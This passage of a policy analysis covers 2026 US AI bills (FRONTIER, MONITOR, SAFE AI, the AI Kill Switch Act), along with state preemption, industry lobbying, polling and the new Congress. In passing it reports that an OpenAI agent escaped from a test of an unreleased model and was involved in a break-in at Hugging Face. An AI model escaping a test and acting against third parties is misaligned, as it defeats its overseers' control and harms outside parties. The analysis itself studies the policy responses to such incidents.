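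The technology industry divided over a different part of the draft. Two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, warned that audits and compulsory data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Three months later, Google and Meta agreed to hire outside auditors under Trump's accord, which let them choose the auditor and imposed no fine. Under the draft, the government would license the auditor, the developer would have to report the hazards the auditor found, and a violation could bring a $1 million fine.

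In July Trahan and Obernolte split the draft into 11 bills and put its main safety rules in a separate one, the FRONTIER Act. The act would let the Commerce Department license private organisations to check developers' work, and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of private verification, supported the bill but wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was close. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also praised it. The bill would still bar states from adding certain duties on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports.

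On 19 November Trahan proposed to reverse that part. Her revised version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could still go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. By meeting the unions' and advocates' main demand, Trahan may have lost her Republican partner. She has also given up what many companies most wanted from a federal law, relief from different rules in every state. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by a group of senators who took the other side. It would let the government block unsafe models but override state AI laws.

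Downstream customers have a smaller part in this fight. The BSA probably comes closest to speaking for them, since some business-software companies build products on other developers' models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), companies that only use AI tools would have the lightest duties under FRONTIER. They therefore have less reason to lobby. There is little public evidence of where bank, hospital and law-firm associations stand.

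### MONITOR, SAFE AI and the kill switch

Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than FRONTIER by requiring developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies, citing Congress's failure to regulate social media (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The licence is the provision most likely to draw opposition. Thierer objects even to informal licensing, and Sriram Krishnan, who had recently left his post as the White House's senior AI adviser, said over the summer that there would be no "FDA for AI".

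The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The tests would therefore cover unreleased models like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Maloy supports the bill partly because it lets Utah set its own safeguards, as she explains in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

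| | FRONTIER, as revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the model | Private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators |
| Power over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Government sets standards and can block a model |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Clause most open to dispute | State laws | The licence | Limits on the pace of development |

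SAFE AI would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or the resources used to build them. For example, CAISI might cap the computing power for a company's next model, or require a person to approve experiments that an AI system has designed. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's most important feature because it could stop companies from fully automating AI research. A company that would accept a 30-day test might well reject such a limit, because the limit would slow its research as well as its sales.

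The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so OpenAI would be liable to a company in Hugging Face's position. The rule would be harder to apply if a hospital had built its own agent on OpenAI's model and given it the wrong instructions, because a court would have to separate OpenAI's mistake from the hospital's. Lorica raises this problem about liability in general.

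Although the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues, who otherwise admire the bill, call that a very long wait.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a narrower bill. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most expensive models to keep a way of shutting them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill came two days after the Hugging Face disclosure but might not have covered the incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas OpenAI's agent escaped from a test of an unreleased model.

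It is unclear how much of this the leading developers would accept. Representative Sam Liccardo of California says that developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Amodei's and OpenAI's plans suggest that developers could also accept compulsory tests. Neither plan shows whether the company would support a particular licence, fine or limit on growth once Congress was ready to vote on it. OpenAI's retreat from licensing between 2023 and 2024 is a reason for caution.

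### What the polls and the election can explain

In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". Earlier in the year, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That survey came before the summer's incidents, so they cannot have created the demand for regulation, though they may have strengthened it. Neither question covered whether people would prefer a licence or an audit, or what they would give up for either.

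Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. An exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't show how many voters were worried about rogue agents and how many were angry about data centres' effect on electricity prices. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about data centres.

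The new Democratic majorities will decide which bills get hearings, but they can't pass a law without Republican votes, and SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

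Trump may be the greatest obstacle, since he has resisted almost anything that could slow the industry. Some Republicans have moved the other way, and Moran now helps lead a bipartisan House group on AI safety. In 2025 the Senate also voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, which shows that Republican senators will sometimes abandon the industry's position. But many conservatives find it easier to leave states alone, as that vote did, than to create a federal regulator.

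Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, while Trahan wants licensed auditors. As of early December, there was no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

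It is harder to tell how political spending will affect the bills, because a company may give money to stop a bill, weaken it or get its preferred version passed, and spending totals don't show which. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt frontier development, but developers can afford to spend far more. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on AI in the 2028 election to far exceed what donors spent on the midterms.

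State laws may give developers a stronger reason to bargain. California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has asked the industry whether it would rather have rules from Washington or from 50 states. Under the three main bills as they stand, the industry could face both federal and state rules.
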